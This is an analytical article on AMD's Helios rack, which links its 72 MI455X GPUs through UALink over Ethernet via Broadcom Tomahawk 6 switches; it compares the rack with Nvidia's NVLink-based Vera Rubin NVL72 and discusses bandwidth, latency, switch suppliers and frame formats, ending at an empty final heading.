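# UALink over Ethernet in AMD's first Helios MI455X racks, compared with Nvidia's NVLink

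## Scale-up networks, UALink and the two racks

Helios is AMD's rack-sized AI computer. It connects 72 MI455X graphics processors (GPUs) so that each can read and write the others' memory and software can use the whole rack as one unit. Traffic between the GPUs follows Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), an open industry standard, but the first racks send it through ordinary Ethernet switches because switches built for UALink were not ready in time. AMD calls this UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). The main competitor to Helios is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which also has 72 GPUs and connects them with NVLink, which Nvidia designed solely for this purpose.

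### Why one model needs many GPUs

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that the GPU multiplies with the text it is processing. To run fast, the model needs its parameters in the GPU's own memory, and the largest models do not fit into one GPU. In *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 810 GB. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB, of which software can use about 80%, so the parameters alone require at least 13 GPUs, and the model needs more memory for data about the text. Newer GPUs have more memory, but models have grown too. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 5.6 TB at the same precision. If software can again use 80% of the memory, that requires at least 17 MI455X GPUs, which have 432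 GB each.

Engineers can divide a model across GPUs in several ways. The simplest, pipeline parallelism, gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers (Llama 3.1 405B has 126), so each GPU only has to pass its output to the next. This puts little load on the network, but GPUs sit idle while they wait their turn. Tensor parallelism instead splits each layer across all the GPUs, which work on it at the same time. This produces answers faster but requires constant communication between the GPUs.

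Suppose four GPUs share a layer. Each holds a quarter of the layer's parameters and computes a partial result. The layer's output is the sum of the four partial results, and all four GPUs need it before they can continue. If the partial results for one entry are 3, 1, 4 and 2, every GPU must end up with 10. This exchange is called an all-reduce, and it is a collective operation, meaning that many GPUs take part at once.

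A common way to carry out an all-reduce is to arrange the GPUs in a ring. Each of the four GPUs splits its result into quarters. In each of the first three steps, every GPU passes a quarter to its neighbour, which adds it to its own matching quarter. Each GPU then holds one finished quarter, and three more steps pass the finished quarters to the other GPUs. In total, each GPU sends one and a half times the size of the result and waits for a neighbour six times.

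In the usual form of tensor parallelism, this happens twice per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model generates. In *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, Mirzaei and Mitra (2026) profiled models running on several GPUs and found that communication could take 30–40% of generation time.

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, which leads to a different communication pattern. Their layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them (eight of 256 in DeepSeek-V3). Expert parallelism places different experts on different GPUs. With four GPUs, each holding its own batch of tokens, every GPU sends a different set of tokens to each of the other three. In this exchange, called an all-to-all, twelve sets of tokens cross the network at once, and twelve sets of results return when the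 experts have finished. The sets vary in size because some experts receive more tokens than others, and a GPU that hosts a heavily used expert can become a bottleneck.

*Inference economics of language models* (2025) compares the two patterns and finds that expert parallelism generates much less network traffic. It recommends using expert parallelism as far as possible whenever a model has more experts than there are GPUs to run it. For models with hundreds of experts, this is a reason to put 72 GPUs, rather than eight, on one fast network.

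All-reduces and all-to-alls happen partway through a computation, and the GPUs usually have little else to do until they finish. Operators therefore try to keep them on a scale-up network, the fast network inside a rack. A slower scale-out network joins the racks into a cluster. It is fast enough for less urgent work, such as combining the training updates of several copies of a model, and copies that only answer users' questions hardly need to communicate with one another. Xu and colleagues list a current high-end scale-out network adapter at 100 GB/s per port, which several GPUs may have to share. For Helios, AMD lists up to 260 TB/s for the scale-up network and 43 TB/s for the scale-out network, a ratio of about six to one.

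### Bandwidth and latency

The links in a scale-up network are made up of lanes, each with one serial channel in each direction. A circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) at each end converts the chip's outgoing data into a serial stream of bits and converts the incoming stream back into data. A lane in Helios carries about 200 Gbit/s (25 GB/s) each way, and a GPU uses many lanes in parallel.

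Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can move per second. Vendors usually quote two-way bandwidth, the sum of both directions. AMD's figure of 3.6 TB/s per GPU means that each GPU can send 1.8 TB/s and receive 1.8 TB/s at the same time. The rack's 72 GPUs together have about 260 TB/s. Estimates of what a model needs normally count only one direction, so the advertised figure has to be halved before the two can be compared.

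Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message. Xu and colleagues combine it with bandwidth in a standard approximation for the time *T* that a collective operation takes:

*T* ≈ *r* × *α* + *D* / *B*

Here *r* is the number of sequential rounds (six in the ring of four GPUs), *α* is the fixed delay of each round, *D* is the amount of data each GPU sends, and *B* is the bandwidth it actually gets in one direction. The fixed delay includes the time the GPUs need to start and synchronize the exchange and the time spent in cables and switches.

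Whether the fixed delay or the bandwidth term in the formula matters more depends on the workload. Xu and colleagues consider eight GPUs running Llama 3.1 405B with tensor parallelism and processing 8,192 tokens of input. Each GPU has to send about 470 MB per all-reduce. To finish in one to two milliseconds, it needs 235 to 470 GB/s of bandwidth, and the fixed delay hardly matters.

Writing the answer is another matter, because the model produces one token at a time. The result to be summed is now only 33 KB, but there are 252 all-reduces per token, two for each of the 126 layers. If a token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds, and communication may use a tenth of that, each all-reduce has to finish in roughly 4 to 10 microseconds. At 1.8 TB/s, moving the data itself takes about 0.03 microseconds, so more bandwidth would be of almost no help. An extra 0.3 microseconds of delay per round, on the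 other hand, would add about 4 microseconds over the 14 rounds of an eight-GPU ring and use up the tighter budget completely. (Software often picks a scheme with fewer rounds for small messages, which softens the effect.)

These are illustrative calculations, but measurements on Nvidia hardware fall in a similar range. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) reports that tokens took 16.6 to 17.8 microseconds to reach their experts and return, with one token per GPU and between 8 and 64 GPUs of a single NVL72 rack. A second method, in which each GPU waits for a separate signal from every other, took 43 to 48 microseconds on the same rack. Software alone can therefore more than double the delay, so it is hard to judge a network's quality from the speed of a finished system.

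Tail latency, the delay of the slowest messages, matters as well as average latency, because an all-to-all exchange ends only when its last message arrives. An exchange among the rack's 72 GPUs sends 5,112 messages across the network, so if just one message in a thousand runs late, nearly every exchange will contain a late one.

### From an eight-GPU mesh to a switched rack

AMD's earlier systems had no scale-up switch. Xu and colleagues describe its MI300X and MI325X servers as a full mesh of eight GPUs, in which each GPU has a direct link to each of the other seven over AMD's own Infinity Fabric. *TASP* (2025) lists Huawei's Ascend 910B and Intel's Gaudi 3 as other processors wired this way. AMD stayed with eight GPUs up to the MI355X, the predecessor of the MI455X.

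A mesh is simple and fast because messages travel directly between GPUs, but it wastes bandwidth. In an eight-GPU mesh, each GPU divides its lanes among seven neighbours, so six sevenths of its capacity goes unused when it has data for only one of them. The number of links also grows with the square of the number of GPUs. Eight GPUs need 28 links, while 72 would need 2,556, with 71 ending at each GPU. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* gives this as the reason Helios has switches.

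A scale-up switch is a chip with many ports. It reads the destination of each incoming packet and forwards the packet through the port that leads there. A GPU then needs links only to the switches, and can direct all of its bandwidth at whichever GPU it has data for. But every message spends some time inside a switch, and messages that need the same output port at the same time have to queue. The mesh has neither delay, so both are new to AMD's scale-up networks, whatever kind of switch the company chose.

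### NVLink, UALink and Ethernet

Nvidia announced NVLink in 2014 and shipped the first products with it in 2016. NVLink too began without switches. The DGX-1, an early eight-GPU server, had direct links between only some pairs of GPUs, and the other pairs had to use PCIe, the slower general-purpose connection inside a computer. Nvidia later added a switch chip, NVSwitch, which connects all 72 GPUs to one another in its NVL72 racks. The switches in the Vera Rubin rack, which uses sixth-generation NVLink, can also do part of the arithmetic of a collective operation. Nvidia controls the specification, and NVLink has been used in production for years.

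Nvidia's competitors and some of its largest customers developed UALink as an alternative to NVLink. On 30 May 2024, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft announced that they would write an open standard for scale-up networks. According to their announcement on Business Wire, the standard would connect up to 1,024 accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and let each of them load from and store to the others' memory directly. Jackson (2024), in *UALink*, noted the absence of Nvidia, which had an equivalent technology and perhaps did not want to share it with its closest rivals. The founders incorporated the UALink Consortium in October 2024. They had hoped to finish the first specification by that autumn, but it came out in April 2025.

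The board members listed in HPCwire's *Ultra Accelerator Link Consortium Launches with Industry Leaders* (2024) include two new companies, Amazon Web Services and Astera Labs, but no longer include Broadcom. In April 2025, Broadcom published its own Ethernet-based scale-up design. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 Ethernet switch chip carries UALink traffic in the first Helios racks.

Ethernet is the general-purpose network used in offices and data centres, and many companies make compatible switches, cables and test equipment for it. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* says it appeals to operators because they can apply four decades of Ethernet tools and practice to AI clusters. UALink is a specialized link, but its 200 Gbit/s version takes its electrical signalling from the Ethernet standard. The two are still not compatible, because an Ethernet switch cannot forward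 native UALink traffic, which runs on UALink's own link layer, until it has been packed into a form the switch can read.

### Helios and Vera Rubin NVL72

Both racks consist of trays that slide in from the front. Compute trays hold the GPUs and the ordinary processors (CPUs) that send them work, and switch trays hold the scale-up switches.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 AMD MI455X | 72 Nvidia Rubin |
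| Memory per GPU | 432 GB | 288 GB |
| CPUs | 18 AMD Venice | 36 Nvidia Vera |
| Compute trays | 18, with four GPUs each | 18, with four GPUs each |
| Switch trays | 6 | 9 |
| Scale-up network | UALoE through Broadcom Tomahawk 6 switches | NVLink 6 through NVSwitch |
| Rack | Open Rack Wide, double width | Nvidia MGX, single width |

AMD describes Helios as a reference design from which server makers build systems under their own names, and does not sell it as a finished product. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn showed one such system in June 2026. The double-width rack format comes from Meta. The rack has twelve Tomahawk 6 switch chips, two in each switch tray, and every GPU can reach every other through just one of them. Because traffic spreads over all twelve, AMD expects the failure of one chip to reduce bandwidth by about 8% without cutting off any GPU.

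Nvidia also relies on other companies to build its racks, but it designs more of the contents itself, including the CPUs and the scale-up switches. In 2025 it called its Vera Rubin rack the NVL144, counting each of the two large pieces of silicon in a Rubin package. In January 2026 it went back to counting packages and using the name NVL72. The rack had 72 packages under both names, so older comparisons between a "144-GPU" Nvidia rack and a 72-GPU AMD rack refer to machines with the same number of GPU packages.

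Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet gives its scale-up network the same bandwidth as AMD's, 260 TB/s for the rack and 3.6 TB/s per GPU. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that Nvidia had lowered its specification, and Nvidia's product page now lists 216 TB/s and 3 TB/s. AMD therefore leads in advertised bandwidth. These figures are maximums for the links and don't measure how much of that capacity carries useful data or how long a message takes to arrive. How much bandwidth and time, if any, does Helios lose by sending its traffic through Ethernet switches?

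## What was reported about the first racks, and why they use Ethernet

In June 2026, several of AMD's partners showed Helios racks at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei. All of these racks used UALink over Ethernet (UALoE), according to Anton Shilov's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (Tom's Hardware, 4 June 2026). Shilov expected the racks to become available later in the year. He wrote that Helios systems with "true" UALink, meaning native UALink switches, would also be available, but gave no date.

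On paper, Tom's Hardware put Helios behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 in computing speed and ahead in memory capacity. The two were level in scale-up bandwidth because Nvidia had not yet lowered its figure. But Shilov warned that Helios might not turn all of that bandwidth into performance. Ethernet was designed as a general-purpose network, not to join AI accelerators into one machine. It might therefore have higher latency, lose more bandwidth to protocol overhead and have less predictable timing than a dedicated scale-up network. He was most concerned about large training jobs, in which all 72 GPUs have to work in step.

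He offered these as possibilities. The article has no measurements of latency, overhead or timing, and no estimate of how much performance the rack might lose. He argued from Ethernet's original purpose, which is weak evidence about a switch chip from the 2020s. He was also tentative about why the racks used Ethernet, writing that it was "likely" that UALink switches were unfinished and that AMD's customers still had to validate and qualify them. He did not cite AMD for this. The article does establish which network the racks at the fair used.

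### Earlier announcements

By June 2026, AMD's use of Ethernet had been known for a year. When AMD first presented the Helios design, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis described the network in some detail. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *AMD Advancing AI* on 13 June 2025 that the racks would use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 because the UALink switches from the chip companies Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. They stated this as fact, while Tom's Hardware later called much the same reason likely. They also complained that "UALink over Ethernet" was a new name for an existing AMD protocol and not real UALink, but they still expected the racks to compete with Nvidia's in scale-up bandwidth.

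The first scale-up switch for Helios came from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), one of the founders of UALink. On 2 December 2025, HPE (2025) announced that it would sell Helios racks with the switch, which comes from its Juniper Networking business. HPE developed it with Broadcom, and it has a Tomahawk 6 chip and uses UALoE. AMD (2025) said in its own release the same day that the HPE switch would provide "high-bandwidth connectivity over Ethernet". So AMD had publicly linked Helios to an Ethernet scale-up switch six months before Computex.

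In January 2026, press coverage still left open whether Helios racks would have native UALink. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators*, part of its coverage of the CES electronics show, named four companies that might supply native UALink switches: Astera Labs, Auradine, Enfabrica and XConn. If they delivered in the second half of 2026, there would be Helios racks with native UALink. Otherwise, AMD's systems would have to use UALoE, which the article called "not exactly a way UALink was meant to be used", or go back to direct links between GPUs, as in AMD's earlier servers.

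AMD launched Helios on 23 July 2026, according to a press release by AMD (2026). The accompanying launch text by AMD (2026) and a brochure by AMD (2026) from the same month confirm that the scale-up network is UALoE. Neither document mentions a version with native UALink switches, although the June article had promised "true" UALink racks seven weeks before the launch. The omission does not rule out such a version. Fierce Network reported from the launch that the rack uses the first generation of UALoE, which leaves open the possibility of a second.

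### Stopgap or deliberate choice

AMD may have used Ethernet as a stopgap because nobody could supply UALink switches in time, or it may have wanted Ethernet anyway, as a proven technology with many suppliers. The reason matters to buyers because a better version of the rack may follow soon if Ethernet is a stopgap, while later racks will probably use Ethernet too if AMD wanted it anyway.

SemiAnalysis argues most directly that Ethernet was a stopgap. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (July 2026), Shan, Nishball and Xie wrote that Tomahawk 6 was the only suitable switch available. They said UALink switches with capacities of 57.6 and 115.2 Tbit/s were coming, but were too far off for AMD to design Helios around them.

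Tomahawk 6 also fits the rack poorly because its 512 lanes of 200 Gbit/s don't divide evenly among 72 GPUs. AMD connects each GPU to each of the twelve switches with six lanes, which uses 432 lanes per switch and leaves 80 idle. A 115.2 Tbit/s switch would have 576 such lanes, or eight for each GPU, so nine of these chips could replace the twelve. The GPUs' connections would be no faster, because each GPU has only 72 lanes for the scale-up network.

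There is a further sign that AMD was short of switches and had no objection to native UALink itself. According to Shan and colleagues, the GPUs in Helios already use a form of UALink to reach the network cards that connect the rack to the scale-out network. That link runs from one chip straight to another, so it needs no switch. (The brochure from AMD mentions only PCIe for these cards.)

The design of the GPU points the other way. Chen and colleagues explain that AMD did not build separate circuits for each kind of connection. It gave the GPU 144 general-purpose lanes that can each run several protocols, and the protocols differ in speed:

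| Protocol on the GPU's lanes | Signalling rate per lane |
|---|---|
| Infinity Fabric, AMD's own link | 64 Gbit/s |
| Native UALink | 128 Gbit/s |
| UALoE | 212 Gbit/s |

Shan and colleagues give the same rates for the finished chip. About 200 of the 212 Gbit/s are usable. Half of the 144 lanes serve the scale-up network. If those 72 lanes ran native UALink at 128 Gbit/s each, the GPU could send at most 1.15 TB/s, compared with 1.8 TB/s over Ethernet. On these figures, a native UALink version of Helios would have about a third less bandwidth than the Ethernet one, even if its latency were lower.

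This calculation assumes that the list of speeds is complete. The UALink standard also has a 200 Gbit/s version, which the chip may support even though SemiAnalysis does not list it. Otherwise, the 115.2 Tbit/s switches would make little sense for Helios. But if the list is complete, AMD made Ethernet the fastest connection out of its GPU, and must have done so before June 2025, when Chen and colleagues described the design. In that case, AMD is unlikely to have seen Ethernet purely as an emergency measure.

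Chen and colleagues believe AMD had learned from its MI300X that its GPU-to-GPU link was much worse than NVLink, and knew that it lacked the engineers to build an equivalent of NVSwitch. In their view, it also did not want to compete with its partners by making every part of the system itself, so it built a GPU that could work with almost any switch other companies might produce. They call this a "shotgun approach" and warn that circuits that handle so many protocols are very hard to engineer.

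This account is an analyst's reading of AMD's thinking, but it fits the facts better than either simple explanation. AMD needed another company's switch, prepared for more than one kind, and used the one that was available. Buyers have no alternative to UALoE because the UALink switches are late, but that delay doesn't show that AMD would have preferred native UALink if it had been ready.

The argument that Ethernet is proven is partly right, but it applies more to the components than to the complete system. Tom's Hardware noted in June that hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) already use Ethernet switch chips and cables and have qualified them for their data centres, which speeds up deployment. Ethernet has also displaced a specialized network before. Fierce Network cites figures from the market researcher Dell'Oro for the networks that connect AI servers to one another.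 InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers, had roughly 80% of that market in 2023. Ethernet overtook it in 2025 and made up about two thirds of switch sales for AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026.

But those were mostly scale-out networks, where latency matters less. Nobody had run UALoE at scale before Helios, so although the switches and cables are familiar, buyers are the first to use them for this purpose.

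### Openness and the single supplier

AMD's public argument for UALoE is that it is open. In its launch text, AMD says customers can use UALoE inside the rack and standard Ethernet outside it to build AI systems from "open, standards-based technologies". In its brochure, AMD promises growth from one rack to many "without proprietary fabrics", a reference to NVLink, and says openness preserves customers' choices from one product generation to the next.

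HPE similarly argues that its switch reduces the customer's dependence on a single vendor and can receive new features sooner because it runs on an open and proven standard. HPE also sells software that automates network management, which it can extend to the scale-up switch. In the same release, Broadcom chief executive Hock Tan promised "ultra-low latency" and lossless networking. Both companies profit from each switch they sell, and neither gave a latency figure.

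The most developed version of the argument comes from the research firm Futurum. Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, considers openness a more durable advantage than anything on the specification sheet, because Nvidia can catch up on specifications within a year. Hyperscalers, he argues, can replace the switches and network cards in Helios, and eventually even the accelerators, without giving up the rack design. NVLink ties its users to Nvidia's plans. For a company that will buy several generations of hardware, the freedom to switch suppliers becomes more valuable over time. But Burke attaches a condition: the advantage is real only if other companies actually ship switches and servers for the rack. (Futurum discloses that it has worked for many technology companies, including some of those in the article.)

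Shan and colleagues doubt that the condition holds. They write that a design with bought-in switches gives customers a wider choice "at least in theory". In July 2026, however, Broadcom was the only company shipping an Ethernet switch chip of about 100 Tbit/s with 200 Gbit/s lanes to other system builders, so AMD had no other choice. AMD's plans therefore depend on how well Broadcom carries out its own. When something goes wrong, engineers at two companies have to work out whose part is at fault. Unlike Nvidia, AMD also cannot design the GPU and the switch for each other.

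The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a scale-up switch consists of a chip and a tray that houses it along with connectors, cooling, a control processor and software. Several companies can make the tray. As ServeTheHome's *HPE brings Juniper Networking into its AMD Helios Rack-Scale AI Orbit* pointed out in December 2025, AMD makes no switch chips, so partners such as HPE can use their own networking products. Large customers can also replace the standard trays, and Shan and colleagues expect Meta's version of the rack to use six 51.2 Tbit/s Minipack Ethernet switches instead. But a buyer who chooses HPE's tray to avoid depending on one vendor still gets Broadcom's chip.

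Even so, a buyer of Helios is in a different position from a buyer of Nvidia's rack, because no rival can offer a replacement NVLink switch without Nvidia's consent. Broadcom leads because it was first with an Ethernet switch chip of this size, and it can lose that lead. On 1 June 2026 the networking journalist Carroll reported that Marvell had launched the Teralynx T100, an Ethernet switch chip with the same 102.4 Tbit/s capacity. *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) presents the chip's many ports and low latency as its main attractions.

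Shan and colleagues were writing about chips that were already shipping, so the launch does not contradict them. It came too late for the first Helios racks because switch trays take time to design and test. It may give AMD a second source of Ethernet switch chips for later racks, provided that the T100 works with UALoE.

### Native UALink switches in December 2026

The companies that might have supplied native UALink switches have made uneven progress, and one of the most important has given up.

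| Company | Position in December 2026 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Cancelled its native UALink switches | – |
| XConn | Part of Marvell, which sells its switches for another standard | – |
| Astera Labs | Shipping a scale-up switch, UALink support unconfirmed | 320 lanes |
| Upscale AI | Aimed for a switch in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Not known |
| Auradine, Enfabrica | Possible suppliers in January 2026, no date known | Not known |

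*UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that Marvell had abandoned development of native UALink switches and would concentrate on UALoE and other Ethernet-based products for scale-up networks. Marvell's chief executive explained the decision on a call with investors: "as they say in the networking business, Ethernet always wins". The company had published its quarterly results three days earlier, according to *Marvell Q3 Revenue Hits Record $3.16 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026).

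Marvell had recently expressed a different view publicly. At the Six Five Summit, an industry conference earlier in 2026, the head of its data-centre networking business, Dave Lazovsky, described UALink as one of three main routes for scale-up networks, alongside Ethernet and one company's proprietary design. *AI基础设施撞上“墙”！* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the conference, reports that he considered UALink inherently more efficient than sending Ethernet packets because, like NVLink, it lets a GPU read and write remote memory directly. He also said that Marvell had already put optical links into switches for both Ethernet and UALink.

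Marvell's change of course is better evidence of weak demand for UALink switches than of any technical advantage for Ethernet. The company's own networking chief had judged UALink to be technically superior. But a switch maker has to recover the cost of a large chip from a few customers, and AMD, the most obvious customer for a UALink switch, had built its first rack around Ethernet.

The loss also removes XConn, one of the four companies on the January list. Marvell bought XConn for $540 million, according to *Marvell以5.4亿美元收购XConn*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl. Marvell's website lists XConn's switches among its products for CXL, a standard that lets processors share pools of memory. Marvell expected to send customers samples of one new CXL switch in the third quarter of 2026. CXL switches cannot replace the scale-up switches in Helios.

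Astera Labs has the most advanced product, but it is unclear whether it counts as a UALink switch. In January 2026, the company announced that its Scorpio X switches, designed for scale-up networks, had entered initial production. Support for more ports, optical links and platform-specific protocols was still to come. By May the company had a 320-lane version, which Converge Digest reported was shipping to hyperscalers.

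Burke (2026), in *Astera Labs’ Scorpio Switch Family Adds Hardware Engines*, calls this version the largest "open, memory-semantic" switch in the industry. "Memory-semantic" means that accelerators can read and write memory directly over the network, without software assembling and sending messages. That description fits UALink, but it would fit other protocols too, so it doesn't establish that the chip can carry native UALink traffic. With 320 lanes, the chip is also smaller than Tomahawk 6. Each switch could give each of 72 GPUs four lanes, so a rack that used all of its GPUs' scale-up lanes would need 18 of these chips instead of 12. This calculation doesn't address whether each lane could match the 200 Gbit/s of Helios.

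Upscale AI, a start-up, is the remaining company with a date, and Introl reports that it planned to release a UALink switch in the fourth quarter of 2026. Introl's post is weak evidence, because it also names Broadcom as a supplier of UALink switches even though Broadcom backs its own Ethernet design. Even if Upscale AI meets its target, customers still have to qualify the new chip before a rack maker can sell it in volume. Tom's Hardware listed Auradine and Enfabrica in January but gave no capacity or date for either.

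Chen and colleagues expected the UALink switches from Marvell and Astera Labs to miss late 2026, and that forecast has held up well. Marvell's switches will not arrive, and there is no confirmed native UALink switch for Helios from Astera Labs or any other company.

### Native UALink racks and the MI500

In the June article, Tom's Hardware questioned whether native UALink would ever matter much for Helios. Shilov argued that large operators rarely upgrade installed AI hardware, so a rack that arrives with UALoE will probably keep it. AMD plans to replace the MI455X with the MI500 series in 2027, in a new rack that may need optical links. A Helios rack with native UALink over copper cables would therefore be on the market for less than a year before its successor arrived.

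The known dates support this. Chen and colleagues expected the MI500 in late 2027. Burke reports that AMD has committed to a new generation every year, which after a launch in July 2026 also points to the second half of 2027. Upscale AI has the earliest target for a native switch, December 2026. Even if it met that target and a rack maker could sell a finished system the same month, that system would have about a year before the MI500 arrived. Testing and qualification would shorten that period unless the MI500 were also delayed.

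AMD will still sell Helios after it launches a successor, though. Anthropic, for example, will start installing its first gigawatt of Helios racks in the first half of 2027, according to Fierce Network, and orders that large take time to deliver. The last racks in such an order could in principle use different switches from the first. But Andrew Dieckmann, who runs AMD's data-centre GPU business, said in July 2026 that he expected customers to deploy several gigawatts of Helios over the following year. Most of those racks will probably be in place before anyone could qualify a native switch, and few operators would want two kinds of scale-up network in otherwise identical racks.

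The GPU's lane speed is a more serious obstacle than timing. If the MI455X is limited to 128 Gbit/s per lane with native UALink, a buyer who waited for it would get a rack with lower bandwidth. That rack would make sense only for work where latency matters much more than bandwidth, such as generating text one token at a time for a few users.

Shilov's conclusion therefore seems sound, although he gave no data on how often operators upgrade. Most buyers will use UALoE, with any latency or bandwidth penalty it has, for as long as they run their Helios racks.

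The MI500 will need a different network in any case, because AMD wants to connect more GPUs. According to Burke, AMD's executives said in July that the MI500 would have a larger scale-up network with both copper and optical links. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis described a system called MI500 UAL256 with 256 GPUs, compared with 144 GPU packages in the system they then expected from Nvidia. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, still expected 256 GPUs, spread over three racks.

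The main difficulty is distance, because copper cables weaken fast signals so quickly that they are practical only over short distances, and links between racks are longer than links within one. Shan and colleagues think that the present copper cabling will probably give way to co-packaged copper or co-packaged optics, which attach the cable or the optical converter directly to the chip's package and so shorten the path on which the electrical signal loses strength. In the talk that 张 describes, Lazovsky said he expected scale-up networks to grow from 144 accelerators to about 576, making optical links unavoidable, though Marvell has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such links. Burke notes that AMD has never shipped optical links of this kind in volume, which adds to the risk of a delay.

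It is less clear which protocol the MI500's network will use. The name UAL256 suggests UALink, and Tom's Hardware wrote in June that UALink might run over the optical links, but AMD also applies the UALink name to its Ethernet scheme. The executives' remarks, as Burke reports them, don't make clear which is meant. At least one argument for a purpose-built switch would no longer apply with 256 GPUs, because the 512 lanes of a Tomahawk 6 would provide exactly two for each GPU, while the 576 lanes of a 115.2 Tbit/s UALink switch don't divide evenly among them. Marvell now plans to make switches for UALoE, so AMD may have two large suppliers to choose from if it stays with Ethernet.

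## How UALink traffic is carried over Ethernet

A single UALink write can carry up to 256 bytes, and larger transfers consist of many such writes. When GPU A writes 256 bytes to the memory of GPU B elsewhere in the rack, native UALink and UALoE both deliver the data but pack and protect it differently.

Before a program on GPU A can write to GPU B's memory, B has to export a region of that memory and A's driver has to import it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *UALink Support*, which covers AMD's driver. All the GPUs share one range of network addresses, with a segment for each GPU. The driver enters B's addresses in A's page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. The program can then write to B's memory just as it writes to A's.

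### A write through native UALink

*Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) explains what each of UALink's four layers does. Kalyanasundharam works for AMD and co-chairs the UALink Consortium's technical task force.

The protocol layer turns the program's instruction into a write request with the memory address and the ID numbers of the two GPUs. Each ID has 10 bits, so a UALink network can have up to 1,024 accelerators. Requests, outgoing data, read responses and write responses have separate channels, so a backlog in one does not have to block the others.

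The transaction layer then packs everything into 64-byte units called flits, each with two 32-byte halves. The data fills four flits. The request takes 16 bytes of another half-flit, or 8 bytes if both ends of the link have stored enough of the address to shorten the request. One flit can hold requests and responses for several GPUs (Onufryk, Kalyanasundharam and Petersen, 2025, *UALink 200G 1.0 Specification Overview*).

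The data link layer gathers these small flits into a 640-byte flit, which includes 8 bytes of headers and a 4-byte checksum for detecting damage. The physical layer then adds forward error correction (FEC), redundant bits that let the receiver repair most transmission errors by itself. This turns each 640-byte flit into one 680-byte code word. The lane signals at 212.5 Gbit/s so that it still delivers 200 Gbit/s with the extra bits included.

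This bottom layer is almost the same as Ethernet's. The main difference is that Ethernet often interleaves four code words, so that a burst of errors does only a little damage to each. UALink can interleave two or none, which is faster but gives less protection against bursts.

The switch has to unpack the 640-byte flit because its contents may be going to different GPUs. It finds the port for B's number and sends the small flits there, to leave in a new 640-byte flit. In APNIC's *Scale-up fabrics* (2025), Juniper Networks engineer Sharada Yeluri argues that fixed-size units make the switch simpler and slightly faster than an Ethernet switch, which handles packets of many sizes.

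GPU B unpacks the request, stores the data and returns a write response of 8 bytes, or 4 if compressed. This response confirms to GPU A that the write is complete. Requests to the same address must stay in order, but responses can return in any order.

### The same write through UALoE

AMD has published the layout of its UALoE links but not the format of the frames, or packets, that they carry over Ethernet. According to AMD's white paper on CDNA 5, the architecture of the MI455X, each GPU has 36 links with two lanes each, and three of the links go to each switch. When software requests a large transfer, one set of circuits splits it into pieces and distributes them among the links, and a second set at the links moves the data. Programs therefore don't need to know how the network is wired.

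Each link has its own UALoE interface inside the GPU package. The interface has less control logic and smaller buffers than an ordinary network card because it handles only memory traffic between GPUs over short distances. It can also encrypt the data. A frame leaving the interface passes through one switch to the matching interface on the receiving GPU. AMD mentions flow control, congestion management and error recovery, but does not explain how they work. It also has not published the headers or the maximum frame size, or said whether one frame can hold several writes.

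Two open formats are the best guide to what UALink over Ethernet (UALoE) probably does. Broadcom's *Scale Up Ethernet Framework* (2025) describes SUE, the company's scheme for connecting accelerators through Ethernet switches. The Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares hardware designs, followed with Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking (ESUN). AMD contributed to ESUN, according to its *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026). Synopsys' *Ethernet Standards for Scale-Up AI* describes ESUN as a common base for switches and network interfaces, to which schemes such as SUE add the functions handled at the endpoints.

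UALoE need not match either of them. OCP released ESUN 1.0 in February 2026, eight months after Chen and colleagues described AMD's design. In August, Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) reported that no commercial switch or network card implemented ESUN 1.0 yet.

If UALoE works like SUE, the GPU gives the link interface the 256 bytes of data and an 18-byte command containing the address and the type of operation. The interface puts them in a queue for GPU B. If more writes for B are already waiting, it packs them into the same frame, up to 4,096 bytes, but it doesn't delay a write to wait for others. It then adds a 4-byte checksum and an 8-byte reliability header that includes a sequence number.

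The frame also needs an address that the switch can read. SUE allows either the standard Ethernet, IP and UDP headers or a short header of 6 or 12 bytes. ESUN keeps the usual Ethernet addresses and replaces the IP header with 4 bytes. IP helps route packets through large networks whose layout can change, but the layout of a scale-up network is fixed when engineers install it.

For the same reason, the operator fills in an ESUN switch's address table in advance, instead of letting the switch learn addresses as an ordinary Ethernet switch does. The switch discards any frame with an unknown address rather than sending copies to every port. It can forward each frame whole because everything inside is for the same GPU.

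GPU B checks the sequence number, unpacks the frame and stores the data. Under SUE, it acknowledges the whole frame in the reliability header of a frame going the other way and sends no separate response to each write. If AMD has kept UALink's rule of one response per write, UALoE must also carry those responses.

### Preventing lost data

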